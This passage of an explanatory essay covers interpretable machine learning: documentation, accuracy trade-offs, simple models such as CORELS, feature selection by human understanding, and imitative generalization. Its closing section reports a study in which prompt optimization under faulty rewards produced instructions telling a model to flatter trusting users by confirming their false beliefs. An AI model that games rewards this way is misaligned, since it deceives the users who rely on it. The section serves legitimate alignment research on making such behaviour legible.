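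They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender's model uses applicants' social media data, which reliably predicts missed payments, though the reason isn't obvious. Journalists discover that the model refuses Black applicants more often, and some of those applicants sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan, and she can only answer that the two are correlated in the data. If the law accepted only features with an intuitive link to repayment, the lender would lose at this point.

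With good records, the engineer might be able to show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that the gap between Black and white applicants was smaller when the data was included. Or she might show that more intuitive features would have worked equally well but were very hard or expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas don't think that either reason should automatically win the case, but they think a court should at least hear such reasons. The first seems a good one, while the second leaves the court to decide how much a lender should have to spend to avoid a strange feature.

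Even with the records, nobody in the imaginary case would know why social media activity goes with missed payments, or whether the connection would last if people began using social media differently. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain both puzzling and hard to judge even with full documentation. We can object to some uses of a prediction without knowing how it works. For example, a lender could use an accurate prediction of default to find vulnerable people and charge them as much as they will bear.

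Documents can also lead people to trust a model without good reason. The participants who saw the most charts about the bar exam model trusted it most, and a company could fill hundreds of pages with detail as accurate and irrelevant as those charts. Records are most useful when they let an outsider check a particular claim, for instance by rerunning the lender's model without the social media data.

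## Should a model give up accuracy for reasons people find plausible?

The lender in the imaginary lawsuit could defend its use of social media data by showing that more intuitive features were too expensive to measure. The choice is harder when a more intuitive feature is available but slightly less accurate.

Suppose a program looks for cancerous cells in microscope images of tissue. One cluster of proteins, A, identifies them with an AUC of 0.99, and another, B, with an AUC of 0.989. Even the best cancer specialists can barely tell A from harmless clusters, while B is big, black and ugly. The two occur together in almost every cancerous cell. The program gives A slightly more weight, and a doctor who learns this objects that B should count for more. Should the developers change the program?

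Using B instead of A would reduce accuracy only slightly, since B ranks one fewer pair of cells in every 1,000 correctly than A does. The clusters coincide in cancerous cells, so the difference must come from healthy ones. If each cluster is either present or absent, B appears in about two more of every 1,000 healthy cells than A does, so a program that relied on B would raise about two extra false alarms.

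Someone who puts accuracy first would still refuse, because the doctor's only reason is how the clusters look. The same person might then ask why anyone accepts much larger losses of accuracy to get explanations. Developers trying to make a model explainable spend time and computing power that could have improved its predictions. They rarely know how accurate the model could have become, so they can't tell how much accuracy they have given up.

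The developers can show that the program responds to A and that A is slightly more closely associated with cancer than B is. One reply is that this already explains the program's use of A, and that the doctor understands the explanation and merely dislikes it. But it doesn't explain why A is associated with cancer.

Another reply is that asking for plausible reasons guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data. The developers could rule out such patterns by testing the clusters many times on patients left out of training. But if all the slides came from one laboratory, A might be a by-product of how that laboratory stains tissue. Suppose B works everywhere, but A has a probability p of being useless elsewhere, with an AUC of 0.5. The expected AUC of A is then 0.99 − 0.49p, which falls below B's 0.989 once p exceeds about 0.2%. So a very small doubt about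 A outweighs its advantage, if doctors know B from many laboratories. A frightening appearance alone is no evidence that B will work elsewhere.

### How often is there a trade-off?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences, complicated models often do no better than simple ones.

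Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A learning program called CORELS produced a much simpler model from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences
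- anyone with more than three past offences.

The two models make similar numbers of each kind of error. The short one also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

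The number λ is how much accuracy developers are willing to give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Readable models can lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from repair notes, inspection records and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions by much more. The most accurate models ended up using only a few meaningful features.

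Rudin also offers a reason to expect good simple models. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. But such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, and finding one can take a lot of computing. The simplest readable model may also be a poor substitute, as logistic regression was for the neural networks in the pneumonia project.

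The argument is weaker for images. Rudin accepts that nobody has a clear definition of an interpretable image classifier, and that limiting a model to a few pixels would make no sense. One alternative is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train. Given a retinal photograph, such a network might show that the optic disc resembles one from a man, but people would still have to work out how.

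Some images clearly do involve a trade-off. The networks for tissue slides lost accuracy when Mouton and colleagues discouraged them from using invisible features.

Rudin is mostly concerned with inscrutable models, but a readable rule can still be nonintuitive. A rule that uses protein cluster A is as short as one that uses B, so developers who want to favour the more plausible feature need some measure of how well people understand each one.

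### Selecting features by how well people understand them

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used a questionnaire that asks people whether they understand what a feature is, how it is measured, and how it relates to the outcome. The researchers reversed the average ratings to give each feature a difficulty score from 1 (easy to understand) to 5 (hard).

The researchers used two public datasets, one for predicting which customers will leave a phone company and the other for predicting who smokes, based on medical measurements. They used a standard method to pick the ten most useful features in each, then kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they also trained models on the five most useful features, regardless of how well people understood them. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two categories.

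| Prediction and type of model | Five most useful features | Five best understood of the top ten | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the company, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | 2.15 to 1.84 |
| Leaving the company, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | 2.06 to 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | 2.56 to 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | 2.56 to 2.20 |

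Accuracy fell by at most about one and a half percentage points, and one model improved slightly. In the smoking data, waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced another blood fat and two liver enzymes. The loss was probably small because each dataset contained several features with much the same information. Giving up a pattern with no familiar substitute would reduce accuracy more.

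The ratings came from only 54 people, with an average of about 14 ratings per feature. Respondents found hearing in the left ear the hardest medical feature to understand, perhaps because they didn't know the measurement scale. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better. The method also needs named features, so people couldn't use it to rate whatever a network responds to in a retinal photograph.

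### Imitative generalization

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to have people judge whole sets of instructions instead of separate features. Many different rules can fit the same training data, and which one a neural network learns depends on technical details, such as which rule is easiest for the training program to find. These details act as a prior, a judgement of how plausible each rule is before anyone looks at the data. Christiano calls this prior "somewhat strange" and would like to replace it with a human one.

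Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs. The people who label the photographs know what dogs look like but can't name the breeds. In the labelled training photographs, every husky stands on snow. In the new photographs, some huskies stand on grass. Two instructions fit the training photographs equally well:

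- A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
- A photograph shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white.

A network might well learn the rule about white pixels, which is a shortcut. Even people who had never heard of huskies would expect a breed's name to depend on the dog, not the ground.

The proposal, called imitative generalization, uses this expectation to choose between the instructions. Let z be a set of instructions, x a photograph and y its label. A computer searches for the z that maximises

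log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to the correct label if they looked at the photograph and assumed the instructions were true. The sum is over all the training photographs. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, written with logarithms so we can add the terms instead of multiplying them.

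People can't judge every possible set of instructions, so they judge a sample, and two models learn to imitate their judgements. Asking someone for an exact probability would be unreasonable, so people only compare two sets at a time and pick the more plausible one.

Suppose people find the description of a wolf-like dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. The description's total then starts higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 points. It stays higher after training because both instructions give the right label for each training photograph, which adds about the same amount to both totals.

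People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the *new* photographs, including huskies on grass. Another network learns to imitate these labels and labels the remaining photographs. This network is therefore used only on photographs like the ones it learned from, and people generalize from huskies on snow to huskies on grass.

Barnes acknowledges that nobody needs this scheme for dogs, because a guide to dog breeds would do. It is meant for patterns too complicated for people to work out from examples, but these may also be too complicated for people to put into words. For example, people who had studied written descriptions still did far worse than the best network at telling men's retinas from women's. Longer instructions and more practice might narrow the gap.

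### Instructions in the form of a labelled network

Barnes therefore considers a version in which z is a neural network with notes attached to its parts. One note might be "neuron 327 detects dog ears", and another "the last neuron detects huskies". The computer searches for weights and notes together. People judge whether the combination is plausible, then label photographs by running the network and assuming the notes are right.

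Labelling the parts of a network lets people use parts they couldn't describe. A blind person with only written instructions would have to calculate the edges of a dog's ear from thousands of pixel values. With the labels, the same person could run the parts for ears, tail and fluffy coat, and would only have to judge whether it makes sense to combine them into "husky".

The notes might be false, however. If someone labelled a snow detector "husky detector", the network would still classify every training photograph correctly, so a person has to catch the mistake. Someone who noticed that snow alone activated the "husky detector" could reject the network as implausible.

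An unexplained predictive feature may have no true description that sounds plausible. For example, if part of a model responds to a faint speckle across the whole photograph, an accurate description might be "detects a speckle that is more common in photographs of dogs". Before seeing any evidence, people would probably think this description unlikely, even if it were correct.

### How much evidence can overcome a low prior?

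New evidence can overcome a low prior. Suppose people give odds of 1 to 1,000 that a strange feature predicts better than a sensible one. We then collect new cases in which the two features point to different answers. We expect the strange feature to be right in 90% of these cases if it is a real predictor, and in 50% if it is worthless.

Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in the strange feature's favour by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the feature is right in 17 of 19 cases, the total factor is 1.8¹⁷ × 0.2² ≈ 870, which brings the odds to 870 to 1,000, or roughly even. If it is right in 36 of 40 cases, the odds are about 2,500 to 1 in its favour.

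| Starting odds against the strange feature | Cases needed for even odds if it is right 90% of the time | Cases needed if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 6 | 114 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 19 | 343 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 38 | 686 |

(The last column compares a feature that we expect to be right in 60% of cases with one that we expect to be right in 50%.)

Even extreme scepticism only doubles the number of cases needed, from 19 to 38. The strength of the feature matters more, because a weak one needs hundreds.

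Some scepticism is sensible when a program has searched through many candidates. Among 10,000 worthless features, about four would be right in at least 17 of 19 cases by luck. Starting with odds of 1 to 1,000 keeps people from believing in any of those four too readily, so plausibility can guard against overfitting.

The protein clusters disagree in at least two of every 1,000 healthy cells, so researchers could find 19 disagreements by checking about 9,500 healthy cells, ideally from several laboratories. Seeing which cluster was right in each case would be better evidence than the doctor's impression of either cluster.

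If two features never disagree, no case changes the odds between the two instructions, so even after a million photographs of huskies on snow, those odds would still equal the prior odds. Nineteen photographs on which the instructions disagreed, such as huskies on grass, could be enough to choose between them, but someone would have to know the correct labels. Christiano and Barnes are mainly interested in questions for which nobody has such labels.

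### The cost of a human prior

If people judge instructions by their prior alone, they will reject true but strange patterns along with shortcuts that seem implausible. Before 2017, eye doctors would probably have given a low prior to any instructions for telling a man's retina from a woman's. People may also choose a shortcut because it seems plausible. Suppose the men in a training set were much older than the women. Doctors know how eyes age, so they might prefer instructions based on signs of age to instructions based on a slightly redder retina. But the instructions based on age would fail for men and women of the same age.

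Research on prompts, the written instructions for language models, shows both a benefit and a drawback of favouring what looks natural. When a computer searches for a prompt that works well on a few examples, it can easily find one that works only on those examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) adds a penalty for prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. When there is little data, this penalty gives tighter mathematical limits on how much worse a prompt can do on new cases than on the examples.

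On the other hand, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* deletes parts of a prompt's worked examples until the rest looks like gibberish. These prompts did as well as or better than prompts from the best automatic methods. A person who judged them by how sensible they looked would have rejected them. Favouring natural text seems most useful when there is too little data to test the alternatives.

### Can people judge how plausible instructions are?

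Critics of imitative generalization object that people are bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, and that this is a large part of why we need science. Defenders reply that no better starting point is available. People can adopt a network's prior if they decide, with as much help as they can get, that it is better than their own. Science also needs a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations and scientists still have to prefer some of them.

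The reply shows that people can't avoid using priors, but it doesn't show that they will judge those priors well. They may not know when to defer to the network. They also tend to overrate combinations of statements that fit together well, as they did with the explanations of Kim's accident. Useful instructions would combine a great many statements, so people might find a long, coherent set more plausible than they should.

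Even a careful judge would struggle to assess a long set of instructions. Suppose it contains 1,000 statements, each 99% certain. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false. The answer depends almost entirely on how the statements are related, and a person can consider only a few at a time.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that small groups of statements may not be enough. Compare these two sets of three statements about a roll:

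- "It is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4"
- "It is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 2 or 3"

In both sets, each statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two are true together with a probability of 1/4. But all three statements in the upper set are true if the roll is 1, so their joint probability is 1/4, while those in the lower set can never all be true. Someone who checked only single statements and pairs would miss this difference.

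### What became of the proposal

Christiano later became less optimistic, commenting that the scheme "seems really hard" and that useful instructions might have to look much like the weights of a neural network. If so, people would again need to understand a network, the problem the proposal was supposed to avoid. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said in 2021 that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work in practice, though the direction seemed right.

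In 2022 Geoffrey Irving and others studied how people might estimate the plausibility of very large sets of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether it is time to give up. Most later posts and comments linking to Barnes's explanation date from 2021 and 2022.

Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026) have since tested a similar idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They compared two ways of improving a language model's score on a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The alternative keeps the weights fixed and has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, so people can read whatever it learns.

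The researchers deliberately used faulty scores that rewarded bad behaviour. In one of three tasks, a model scored higher by agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted it uncritically in the past. The resulting instructions were to check how trusting each user had been, then confirm or debunk the belief accordingly. A person could notice this by reading the instructions, without interpreting weights. When the researchers had a language model delete such passages, the bad behaviour became less common and most of the useful advice remained. In a few cases, however, the remaining text looked harmless but still encouraged the behaviour.

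In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning. The researchers think some strategies may be hard to express in words, although a better search might close part of the gap. A commenter noted that the experiment strongly resembles imitative generalization and knew of no other experiments on it. But unlike imitative generalization, the experiment doesn't use the human prior during the search. The computer chooses instructions by score alone, and someone considers plausibility only afterwards, when deciding which passages to delete. A reader can easily see that an instruction to flatter trusting users is bad, but would find it much harder to decide whether to delete one that improved the score for no apparent reason.
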